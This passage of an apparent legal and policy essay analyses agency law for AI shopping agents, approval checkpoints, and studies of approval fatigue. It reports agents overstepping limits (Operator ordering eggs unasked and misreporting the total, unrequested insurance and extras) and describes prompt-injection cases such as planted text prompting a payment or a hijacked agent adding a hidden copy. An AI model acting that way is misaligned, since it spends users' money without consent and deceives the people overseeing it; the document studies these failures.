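A provider's advertising is a harder case. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), told users that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. But actual authority depends on the user's manifestations, and this one came from the provider. On a literal reading, the user's instruction to "buy the grinder" had no condition attached.

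Section 2.02 also requires an agent to give an instruction "any meaning known by the agent to be ascribed by the principal", which the literal reading overlooks. A provider that advertises a final approval knows that its customers hand over tasks expecting to be asked before the last step. When such a customer says "buy the grinder", the provider knows that the customer means "get it ready and ask me". The advertisement doesn't limit authority by itself, but it changes what the customer's instruction means.

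A promised checkpoint seems to narrow the agent's actual authority when the promise is clear and the user probably saw it, especially if the product has asked for confirmation every time before. The agent may then fill the cart but not place the order without confirmation, as if the user had typed that condition. The argument is weaker if the promise appeared only in a blog post that the user never opened. OpenAI's page also called Operator a research preview and warned that "no system is flawless", but a disclaimer about reliability doesn't weaken the argument much. A provider may admit that its agent will sometimes fail to ask and still know that users expect it to.

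A rule in the system message is different because the user never sees it. OpenAI instructed its Operator model to confirm before the final step of a purchase, but the provider can't read that hidden instruction into the user's request. If it is the only source of the checkpoint, a user who said "buy the grinder" authorized the whole purchase, and an agent that skipped the confirmation broke the provider's rule without exceeding the user's authorization. Similarly, a courier who forgets a company rule to phone before leaving a parcel on a porch has still made the delivery the customer ordered, if the customer wanted the parcel left there.

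The hidden rule is still evidence that the provider thought a reasonable user would want to see the order first, which helps a user whose instructions were ambiguous. It would have helped Fowler, since OpenAI could hardly argue that "find" meant "buy without asking" when its own instructions required approval even for an express purchase. A hidden rule can also be stricter than the user wants, as OpenAI's policy for dots apparently is. In that case, the rule stops the agent from using authority it has.

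The user may also have switched the checkpoint off. Choosing "Skip all approvals" in Claude's browser extension is a manifestation by conduct, and a clear one, because Anthropic tells users to choose it only if they completely trust everything involved in the task. Actual authority no longer stops at the cart on account of the checkpoint. (Claude in Chrome still won't make purchases.)

Turning off the requests doesn't enlarge the task, however. If Fowler had switched off every approval and then asked Operator to find cheap eggs, he still wouldn't have asked it to buy them. His choice would show that he accepted a greater risk of mistakes, which could weaken a claim against the provider, but it wouldn't authorize the purchase.

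When a provider changes a default, the user has not made a choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, automatic approval is now on unless the user switches it off. A user who has always answered approval requests and never noticed the update has not given any new instruction. The provider can reasonably infer consent only once it has told the user plainly about the change and the user has kept using the product.

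### What the merchant can see

In the grocery case, Instacart received an order from Fowler's account, with his saved card and address. Nothing in his article suggests that Instacart knew he had asked only for a search. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes AI agents as proxies inside the user's account, whose authority comes from the account holder and is limited to what the account holder permits. That describes the user's side fairly, but the merchant sees only the account and can't see what the user permitted.

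Apparent authority normally deals with this problem, since private limits on an agent don't reduce it. The same principle applies when a business uses a chatbot to serve customers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, contrasts the chatbot's internal scripts with what the business led customers to believe. Fowler opened an account, stored a card in it and logged in on Operator's browser, and a merchant could reasonably take those acts as permission to order.

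The fit isn't perfect, because Instacart probably thought it was dealing with Fowler himself, and a merchant that doesn't know an agent is present has no belief about the agent's authority. The Restatement's closest rule, section 2.06, covers the reverse situation, in which the third party knows the agent but doesn't know that the agent is acting for a principal. Under that rule, the principal can't rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the third party would reasonably have assumed if it had known about the principal.

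The reason for that rule applies equally to a hidden agent. If Instacart had known that Fowler had given a shopping assistant his login and saved card, it would have assumed the assistant could order groceries.

Fowler's best reply is that he never told Instacart that Operator could buy anything. FBT Gibbons observes that the merchant's belief may rest heavily on signals the platform curated, and only a belief traceable to the user counts. Fowler logged in so Operator could look at prices. But a grocery site uses the same login for looking and buying, so the merchant can't tell which the customer intends.

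The merchant can fall back on section 2.05, which makes a person liable for carelessly causing someone else to believe that a transaction is on that person's account, if the other party justifiably relies on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. Instacart relied on it by having someone buy and deliver the eggs. Whether Fowler was careless is debatable, since he had lent his login to a product whose maker said it should ask before ordering.

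Treating the AI agent as a tool would probably lead to the same result. Nineteenth-century courts faced a similar problem with telegraph errors. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a Maine lumber dealer telegraphed an offer to sell laths at $2.10 a thousand. The telegraph company dropped the word "ten", and the buyer accepted at $2.00. The court held the dealer to the price in the message as delivered and made the telegraph company pay him the difference. An English court had decided the other way in *Henkel v. Pape* (1870), where a garbled telegram turned an order for three rifles into a shipment of fifty, and the buyer had to pay for only three.

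The American approach puts the risk of a faulty messenger on the person who chose it, then lets that person recover from the messenger. The analogy fits a wrong price better than Fowler's order, because the lumber dealer meant to make an offer and Fowler didn't mean to buy. Still, an American court would probably side with Instacart on the contract, at least once the eggs had arrived. Payment law may let a user reverse a charge that contract law would uphold.

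### Keeping the eggs

If a court found that the order didn't bind Fowler when Operator placed it, he could still have made it binding afterwards by ratifying it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes section 4.01, which defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as one done with actual authority. A person can ratify in words or by conduct that justifies assuming consent, such as cooking the eggs.

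The main safeguard is the requirement of knowledge. Under section 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind a person who, without realizing it, lacked knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter and requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events.

Operator's false total matters because a user who read only its report would have accepted an order for $19.68, not $31.43. A gap of more than a third of the price is surely material. But Fowler had the alert from his card company and worked out the charges himself. If he kept and used the eggs after that, he would have trouble denying that he had accepted the deal.

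He could not have kept the eggs and rejected the delivery fee. Case law collected in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a page on California's model jury instruction, bars a principal from accepting only the benefits of a transaction.

Doing nothing is more ambiguous. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that silence alone doesn't express consent, even when the principal knows all the facts. Silence can express consent when earlier dealings have taught the merchant to expect a prompt objection. Keeping a benefit is consistent with consent, but keeping groceries that no merchant wants back is weak evidence of it. A user who disputes the order at once and offers to return the goods has shown that they don't consent, even if nobody collects the goods.

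*Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, suggests that taking a refund from the provider would not count as accepting the order. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The court declined to rule that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, because nothing he signed mentioned that consequence. A goodwill credit from OpenAI would be even weaker evidence that Fowler accepted his contract with Instacart.

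Under section 4.03, a person can ratify only the act of someone who acted, or claimed to act, as that person's agent. For this reason, four of the five defendants in the 2018 Ninth Circuit case couldn't have ratified a marketer's illegal text messages. The fifth had an agency relationship with the marketer, but it didn't know of the violation and had no information that would have prompted a reasonable person to investigate. A user with an unexplained card alert has a weaker argument against ratification than that company did, because the alert is a reason to investigate.

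Software can't be a legal agent, so ratification fits neatly only if the provider is one. If the software is treated as a tool, sales law can supply the contract instead. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer and seller can make a contract through conduct that recognizes one exists. Knowingly using the eggs would probably be enough.

### What the provider owes when the checkpoint fails

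A user who lost to the merchant would have a claim against the provider, much as the lumber dealer had one against Western Union. The claim is simplest if the provider is the user's legal agent. DeMott writes that an agent breaches its duty by exceeding its actual authority, even unknowingly, so OpenAI's good faith would not be a defense. Its statement that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" would help prove what went wrong.

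Ratification can complicate this claim. Traditionally, a principal who accepted the agent's act also released the agent from liability, because the act then counted as authorized from the start. DeMott points out that this can be unfair to a principal who accepts only to avoid a bigger loss, and that the doctrine tends to soften the effect. Section 4.02 of the Restatement makes an exception for that case, so a user who keeps unwanted, perishable groceries because the money is already gone should still be able to bring a claim against the provider.

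If the provider isn't a legal agent, the user's claim must rest on a promise or a misleading statement. OpenAI said on its launch page that it trained Operator to ensure that its user was "always in control", which supports the user. But the same page included hedges such as "should", and OpenAI had published a test in which Operator failed to ask for confirmation about one time in twelve. A court could easily read all this as a description of how the product normally worked, with no guarantee for any particular order.

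Consumer protection law may suit such a claim better than contract law, because the test is whether the overall message misled ordinary customers, few of whom read safety reports. Many state statutes let customers sue, but they usually must still show a link between the statement and their loss. Fowler doesn't write that he left his computer because he expected Operator to ask him first, though that would be a natural reason.

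An ordinary negligence claim is less promising, since American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss. The lawyer's blog internetcases proposes a test based on what the provider designed its software to do, which would also favor OpenAI because it designed Operator to avoid unapproved orders. That is a weakness in the test, because a provider that uses a safeguard as a selling point invites people to hand over their logins, and it can find out why the safeguard fails far more easily than they can.

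Providers can also try to put all the risk on the user in their terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce such a term as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. It also suggests that companies log what the agent did and why. In a dispute over a missed checkpoint, the provider would hold that evidence.

The size of the loss may decide more cases than any of these doctrines. Fowler did not want eggs from Instacart, so he lost $31.43 less whatever the eggs were worth to him. If a user asks for a grinder under $100 and the agent buys the right one for $94.60 without the promised request for confirmation, the provider has broken its promise and may have exceeded its authority, but the user has lost only the chance to refuse. Unless the user can show that they would have refused, there is little to compensate.

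### When the limit reaches the merchant

A checkpoint that exists only in the user's instructions, the provider's advertising or the system message binds at most the user and the provider, because the merchant has no way of knowing about it. Section 3.11 supports a similar conclusion when a user withdraws permission halfway through a task. The agent's apparent authority continues after its actual authority ends, until the merchant can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

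Knowing in general that an agent has checkpoints doesn't change this, and may even help the merchant. OpenAI named Instacart as a partner in Operator's launch and quoted its chief product officer on the same page that described the approval step. If Instacart had recognized the order as Operator's, it would have had reason to think Fowler had approved it. A merchant's reliance on such an order is more reasonable when the checkpoint has a better reputation. But Instacart's belief would rest on OpenAI's statement, so it would still need something Fowler did, such as storing his card, to establish apparent authority.

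A merchant that can see that a payment token is limited to $20 cannot reasonably believe the agent has authority to spend $31.43. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that show merchants the limits of a user's authorization for an agent to buy. If a merchant learns this way that every order needs the user's approval, and this order arrives with no record of one, the merchant has notice of the limit and takes a risk by shipping. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that, without a proof of authorization that everyone accepts, many merchants will apply their existing fraud controls and block agents' payments.

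If the merchant reasonably believed the agent had authority when it accepted the order, a message from the user ten minutes later doesn't undo the contract, although the site's policy may let the user cancel. The message does weaken the merchant's case if the merchant has to fall back on section 2.05, because a merchant that hasn't yet picked or packed anything has not relied on the order to its detriment.

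A merchant that built the agent cannot use ignorance as a defense. If a store's own shopping assistant promises to ask before ordering from that store, then orders without asking, the store knows both what it promised and that the user never approved. The user can hold the store to the checkpoint as both provider and merchant.

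## What an approval covers when the act differs from the request

Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking him. In other disputes, the agent will ask and the user will read and approve the request, but the order will differ from it. The order may have a higher price, stricter conditions, or a second item that the agent added.

The click is a new manifestation from the user to the provider. Like the first instruction, it can create actual authority, and it can come at any time. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a principal's continuing power to give interim instructions, which the agent must interpret in light of what the principal wants when the agent acts. An approval can therefore add authority that the first instruction did not give. If Operator had shown Fowler "Order eggs from Instacart, $31.43" and he had approved, he would have authorized a purchase after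 first asking only for a search.

A user who clicks "Approve" adopts words that someone else wrote, unlike a user who types "buy the 7 a.m. flight," so the text of the request determines what the user expressly authorized. Authority for anything else has to come from the original instruction or from the rule that covers "necessary or incidental" acts. Vague wording in the request should usually count against the provider, which wrote it and knows what it left out.

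A user's answer to a question about something else doesn't approve the act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that may need to know why a customer wants to cancel an order. The customer's reason supplies a fact, but the system still has to present the cancellation itself for approval. A user who answers "aisle" to a question about seats hasn't approved a fare.

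A refusal also limits an agent's authority. Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a principal can revoke authority by telling the agent. A user who declines a $412 flight probably still wants a flight, but the agent can't book the same one on another site.

### Design choices that set the wording

Providers decide in advance what users approve and how much they see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent works. Most of these ask about a single command or call. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code.

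An approval of one step covers little beyond that step, while an approval of a plan covers more because the plan leaves details to the agent. If the user approves "book a flight, then a hotel near the venue", the agent can reasonably choose the airline, but it has no express authority to pay a particular price unless the plan includes one. Some systems also offer "always allow", a standing approval that covers later actions the user won't see individually.

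Approval requests also differ in how much they show the user. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default used prompts amounting to "Allow this action?" with no context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed a preview of the changes for file edits and the raw command for commands, which is exact but means little to most people. A user who approves "Allow this action?" has added almost nothing to the original instruction, because the prompt doesn't identify a particular act.

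The choices a product gives the user also matter. Some products let the user only allow or refuse an action, so a user offered a flight bundled with insurance cannot approve the flight alone. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it. A user who changes "$412" to "$412 including all extras" has written an express limit, which is much better evidence of what the user wanted than a click.

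Another choice is who writes the description. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared a summary written by the agent with a card that separate software builds from the transaction data. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. An attacker has taken control of the agent, which adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's summary describes the email correctly but omits the copy, while the card lists both addresses. The researchers gave each version to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the summary and all 15 refused the card. (They tested no people.)

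A user who approved that summary authorized the email to the boss but not the copy, because the summary didn't mention it. A user who approved the card would have authorized both. The exact card also benefits an honest provider, because the user's approval then covers what the agent actually did.

Exact details may still not be enough if the user can't see how the action relates to earlier ones. Suppose a user tells an agent never to share salary data outside the company. The agent copies salaries into a spreadsheet and later asks, "Share spreadsheet with Ana?" Ana is an outside consultant. The request is accurate, and the user approves it. But an agent that knew what was in the spreadsheet could not reasonably take this as permission to break the earlier rule, because the request mentioned neither the salaries nor the rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)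 recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, along with the combined effect of the new action and the earlier steps.

### A flight for $412

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a cheap flight to Denver on a Friday three weeks away. The agent chooses one and asks the user to approve "Flight, $412". After the user approves, the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket from the airline for $412 and a $38 travel insurance policy from a separate insurer, charging the user's card $450 in total.

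The user expressly authorized the seat at that price. Both sides knew that "flight" meant the flight to Denver on that Friday. The approval would not have covered a Saturday booking, even though the word "flight" also describes it.

The agent probably had implied authority to accept the nonrefundable condition, because it had to choose a fare type and the user had asked for a cheap one. The case for implied authority would be weaker if the user had mentioned that the meeting might move, or if a refundable ticket on the same plane cost $415.

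Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, uses a nonrefundable fare as an example of an ordinary dispute about terms the user never reviewed. Patel thinks a user whose agent went through the checkout has a better argument that the process was unfair than someone who personally clicked past the terms. Courts usually require an unfair term as well as an unfair process, though, and many travelers choose nonrefundable fares. The user may not need the argument, because for bookings made at least a week before departure, US airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel free during that time.

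The user didn't authorize the insurance. The request listed one item and one amount, and the policy was a separate contract with another company that raised the cost by 9% and wasn't required for the flight. FBT Gibbons warns that a bundling feature may add extras that the agent treats as part of the user's goal, which would explain the purchase but not make it authorized. The insurance might have been authorized if the user had said "book it the usual way" and had always bought insurance before. Davis Wright Tremaine gives "order my regular grocery order every Sunday" as an example of an instruction that confers implied authority, and past orders show what that instruction means.

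The same purchases come out differently if the request has different wording.

| Text the user approved | Seat at $412 | Nonrefundable condition | $38 insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flight, $412" | Express | Probably implied | Not authorized |
| "Nonrefundable flight, $412" | Express | Express | Not authorized |
| "Flight, $412; insurance from another company, $38" | Express | Probably implied | Express |
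| "Travel costs, up to $450" | Implied | Probably implied | Arguable |

The user can keep the ticket and reject the policy because the two purchases are separate deals with different sellers. If the airline had sold both as a $450 package, the user would probably have to accept or reject the whole package.

A user who knowingly keeps the package might also ratify terms they hadn't discovered. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a business knew that its agent had made an unauthorized contract but didn't know all of its terms. The business accepted some of the benefits, and the court held that it had ratified the whole contract. The decision is hard to reconcile with the modern rule that ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, unless the business had chosen not to learn the other terms.

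### When the summary was wrong

If the request described the $412 ticket as refundable and it wasn't, the agent exceeded its actual authority by buying it, because the user authorized a refundable ticket. This is true even if the model misread the fare page. The provider can't reasonably treat approval of a refundable ticket as approval of a nonrefundable one.

The airline may still be able to hold the user to the purchase through apparent authority. The user would then have to rely on the law of mistake or misrepresentation, which sometimes lets a person undo an otherwise binding contract.

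Section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, sets out when a party can void a contract because of its own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the deal materially worse for that party, who must not have borne the risk of the mistake. Either enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

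The user probably doesn't meet the last requirement. The airline described the fare correctly and had no way of knowing that the agent had misreported it. Holding someone to an ordinary nonrefundable ticket also isn't unconscionable. The result would be different if the order reached the airline with a note reading "refundable fares only".

That note could matter even if no employee read it, because "reason to know" doesn't require actual knowledge and is easier to show than the knowledge Quoine failed to prove B2C2 had.

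Misrepresentation law protects the user more in one respect. Under section 164, a person can avoid a contract if a material misstatement by the other party, even an innocent one, induced them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. If the airline's own page had wrongly labeled the fare "refundable", the user should be able to cancel, even though the label reached them through the agent's summary.

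Here, however, the false statement came from the provider's software. Section 164 also covers misstatements by someone outside the contract, but protects a merchant that had no reason to know of the misstatement and, in good faith, gave value or materially relied on the deal. An airline that has issued the ticket and stopped selling the seat has a strong claim to that protection. If the provider is the user's legal agent, the user's position is weaker still, because the mistake came from the user's own side.

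UETA section 10, the rule on errors mentioned earlier, doesn't help much either. It lets an individual escape the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if that program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends confirmation prompts partly because of this rule. The rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1. In the flight example, the software made the error, and the airline's checkout page offered a chance to correct it, but only the agent saw that page.

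A summary can also be accurate but leave out the provider's own interest. Suppose the user approved the insurance and the provider earned an undisclosed commission on it. If the provider is the user's legal agent, the approval authorizes the purchase but doesn't excuse the commission. DeMott explains that an agreement about what an agent may do can be effective even if one side withholds information. Under section 8.06, consent to disloyal conduct is effective only if the agent discloses all the material facts.

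Customers have trouble invoking that rule when a company denies being their agent. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, customers bid for hotel rooms, and Priceline kept the difference between their bids and the lower rates it paid. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent and should have told them about the difference. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because they had not adequately alleged an agency relationship.

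### When the price or terms changed after approval

Airline fares can change between the user's approval and the agent's final click. If the user approves a fare of $412 and the price rises to $431, the approval doesn't cover the new price, even if the user might not have minded paying another 5%. The user approved an exact figure, and the agent could have asked again. If the price falls to $395 and nothing else has changed, the agent can reasonably assume that the user is happy to pay less.

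A change in circumstances can end the authority even if the price stays the same. Under section 3.09, authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice payment and then blocks the vendor. Under the paper's design, the block cancels the approval even though the invoice hasn't changed. A court applying section 3.09 should reach the same result if the agent had notice of the block.

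The design is stricter than the law because any changed value cancels the approval, so a fare that fell to $395 would trigger a new request. This avoids later arguments about which changes the user would have accepted.

Many tools for building agents don't tie approvals to actions this closely. Kodathala and colleagues could measure the link in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them the action could change after the approval. A logged click at 10:02 is therefore weak evidence that the user approved the order the agent placed at 10:03, unless the provider can also show that the order matched what was on the screen.

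A repeated action needs a new approval as well. If the airline's page freezes and the agent tries again, the user may end up with two tickets after approving one. *Authorization Closure Graph* addresses this by limiting each confirmation to one execution.

### When planted text caused the request

An attacker may also cause the agent to make the request. Suppose text hidden on a travel page leads the agent to ask, "Pay the $60 booking verification fee to Northgate Services?" and the user reads this and approves. The amount and recipient are accurate, so the user has expressly authorized the payment. An approval obtained by fraud is still a manifestation of assent, and the provider can rely on it unless its systems had given it reason to suspect the page.

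The user's remedy depends on who received the money. If Northgate is the attacker, the user can cancel the transaction for fraud and demand the $60 back, but recovering it requires finding Northgate. If the planted text instead led the agent to order $60 of gift cards from an ordinary store, section 164 protects the store once it has delivered the cards in good faith.

The request left out where the idea of a fee came from, the fact that would have mattered most. A user who sees only the amount and the payee will probably assume that the agent found the fee in the airline's terms. Operator's rule that it must check with the user before following instructions on a website was aimed at this problem. A request that read "This page is asking for a $60 fee. Were you expecting one?" would give the user much more information and make it harder for them to claim later that the request was misleading.

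### Whether the merchant may rely on the approval

A merchant that never sees the approval has to rely on apparent authority. If the user had an account and a stored card with the airline in the flight example, the airline is in much the same position as Instacart.

The insurer's case is weaker because the user had no account with the insurer and did nothing directed at it. The agent only typed in a card number. FBT Gibbons describes merchants as relying on "a stack of technical and commercial signals", such as a logged-in session or a successful card payment, none of which necessarily proves that the user authorized this product from this merchant. The user could be liable for carelessly creating the impression of a valid order, but approving one item for $412 does not seem very careless.

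A provider could send merchants a record of the approval, but it would help them only if it matched the order. A record reading "Flight, $412" would help the airline but hurt the insurer, which could see that its policy wasn't mentioned. A bare "user confirmed" flag would contain less information but might seem to give the insurer more to rely on. However, the flag would be the provider's statement, which can't create apparent authority by itself.

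UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts commercial law, wrote the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) as a template that countries can choose to enact. Under article 7, an automated action can still count as a party's own even if its outcome was unexpected. Under article 8, which UNCITRAL printed in brackets, the other side can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The insurer could probably rely on the order if it received only the order and a card number, but probably not if it also received the text of the approval.

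The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* says legislation will likely take time. The Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars, is working with UNCITRAL on terms businesses can put in their contracts in the meantime.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European payment law already ties one kind of approval to specific details. Banks and other payment companies must often apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. For remote payments, the European Commission's 2018 technical standards also require dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

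Suppose the user lives in France and the prices are in euros. The bank's app shows €412 and the airline's name, and the user approves the payment there. The resulting code doesn't work if the fare rises to €431, and the agent can't use it to pay the insurer €38. The app also gives the user a description of the payment that the agent didn't write.

Banks can skip the check for some payments of up to €30, so a €25 policy might go through without one. The rule also covers only the payee and the amount, so the bank's screen needn't mention that the ticket is nonrefundable. If a travel site sells the flight and the insurance together, the user will see the site's name and a total of €450, with no breakdown.

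National law, not authentication, decides whether the user has a contract with the airline or the insurer. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes the usual European position, which is close to the American one. The user is bound only within the authority given, subject to apparent authority, and can still invoke mistake or fraud. Rida suggests that a faulty recommendation could cause a mistake, and that an interface that pushes users to click could amount to fraud.

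US law has no general equivalent of dynamic linking for consumer card payments. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a credit card payment is authorized if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, a test that arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. An American user who disputes the $38 as unauthorized therefore has to argue about how far the agent's authority extended. In France, if the payment needed authentication, the bank could compare the amount and payee the user saw with those on the charge.

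## How carefully people read approval requests

A bank screen that shows €412 and the airline's name helps only a payer who looks at it, and the flight example similarly assumed that the user had read "Flight, $412" before clicking. In 2026 several researchers and one provider measured how often people refuse a harmful or unwanted action when an approval request shows it to them. The rates ranged from about one time in seven to about three times in four, but the studies differed in their participants, their tasks and how much information the request showed.

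### Harm that no single step reveals

Some bad actions would get past a careful reader because nothing in the request looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in one vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file breaks the user's rule, because it contains the raw rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

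The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that the user's permissions allow completes a workflow that the user prohibited. The salary spreadsheet for Ana in the previous section is another example. A user can recognize a transfer to a prohibited recipient from the recipient's name, but to catch the invoice problem, the user has to know where the file's contents came from, which an ordinary approval request doesn't show.

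### Four versions of the same request

The researchers tested how much the missing information matters in an experiment that appeared in November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four versions of an approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working on email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six requests were legitimate and six broke the user's rules.

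The plainest version showed only a short description of the action, as many products do. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The last version, which the researchers call a consent ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put them together. In the invoice case, a sentence above the buttons stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The sentence did not call this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the user's rule.

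| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequences assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions, although reviewing requests was their only job and they typically spent 16 seconds on each. They approved a much larger share of the legitimate requests, so they weren't clicking blindly, but in many cases they lacked the facts they needed to tell the two apart. Most of the improvement further down the table came from giving people those facts.

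The gain from assembling the consequences is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The interval around that estimate runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

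With the ledger, volunteers also took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, scored 43 rather than 27 on a standard workload questionnaire, and refused more legitimate requests. The increase in refusals looks small in the table because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one request in 100 were unsafe, then at the experiment's rates, users with the short description would stop four or five of the ten unsafe requests in every 1,000 and refuse about 80 legitimate ones. Users with the ledger would stop seven or eight and refuse about 140.

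Real users would be unlikely to keep refusing at that rate. People look for trouble when they expect it in every second request, but they get used to approving requests when they almost never encounter it. The researchers expect this habituation to be the main risk in real products.

The volunteers also saw consequence statements that were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would write those statements in a real product detected 107 of 120 violations. A user who relied on the statements might look less closely at a request that lacked one.

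### Extras that people accept

The invoice example involves an attacker, but an agent can also go beyond its task by trying to be helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry, and who were therefore more like a shopping agent's customers than programmers are. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

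Yan divided the participants into three groups. One group of 34 answered an approval request for every action. In a group of 44, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). The table shows how often people in the first and last groups approved the unrequested actions when an approval request appeared.

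| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked every time | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
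| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

Some of the approvals behind the 40.3% may have been reasonable, so it is not an error rate. A participant who approved the travel insurance may have thought it was worth $12, in which case the request served its purpose by giving them the choice. Hardly anyone would object to the call to the airport, and without it the figure for people asked every time falls to about 32%. The money and accounts were also imaginary, so approving had no real consequences. It is harder to explain why about a third of those people let the agent permanently delete a work file or read private messages when the day's tasks required neither.

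In the earlier flight example, the agent bought a $38 insurance policy that its request hadn't mentioned. Yan's participants saw the policy and its price in plain language, and 12 of the 34 who answered every request approved it. A well-worded request gives the user a chance to refuse an extra, but an agent, or a provider that earns a commission, can still get many extras accepted by asking.

The people who wrote their own rules approved the most. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Yan can't say why. The groups aren't strictly comparable here, because people whose rule was "never" didn't see the request, which could leave a more permissive group answering it. But most of the rules were "ask", so this probably affected only a few cases. The number of requests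 doesn't explain the difference either, since this group answered about 11 on average and the people asked every time answered 18. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence of how much the checkpoint stops.

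### Approval number fifty

The volunteers in the ledger experiment made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. People who use an agent for their daily work may answer dozens of requests in a session, and many start clicking "approve" without reading or weighing them. This reflexive approval results from approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article on its coding agent, describes as people no longer "paying close attention to what they're approving."

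The largest experiment on this comes from the same company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in some kind of evaluation. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

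Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure, because the article explains why the company was replacing these requests with an automatic reviewer as the default. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and someone paid to finish a task in a disposable environment may care less about a destructive command than a person whose own files are at risk. The article also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous request, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by approving requests faster.

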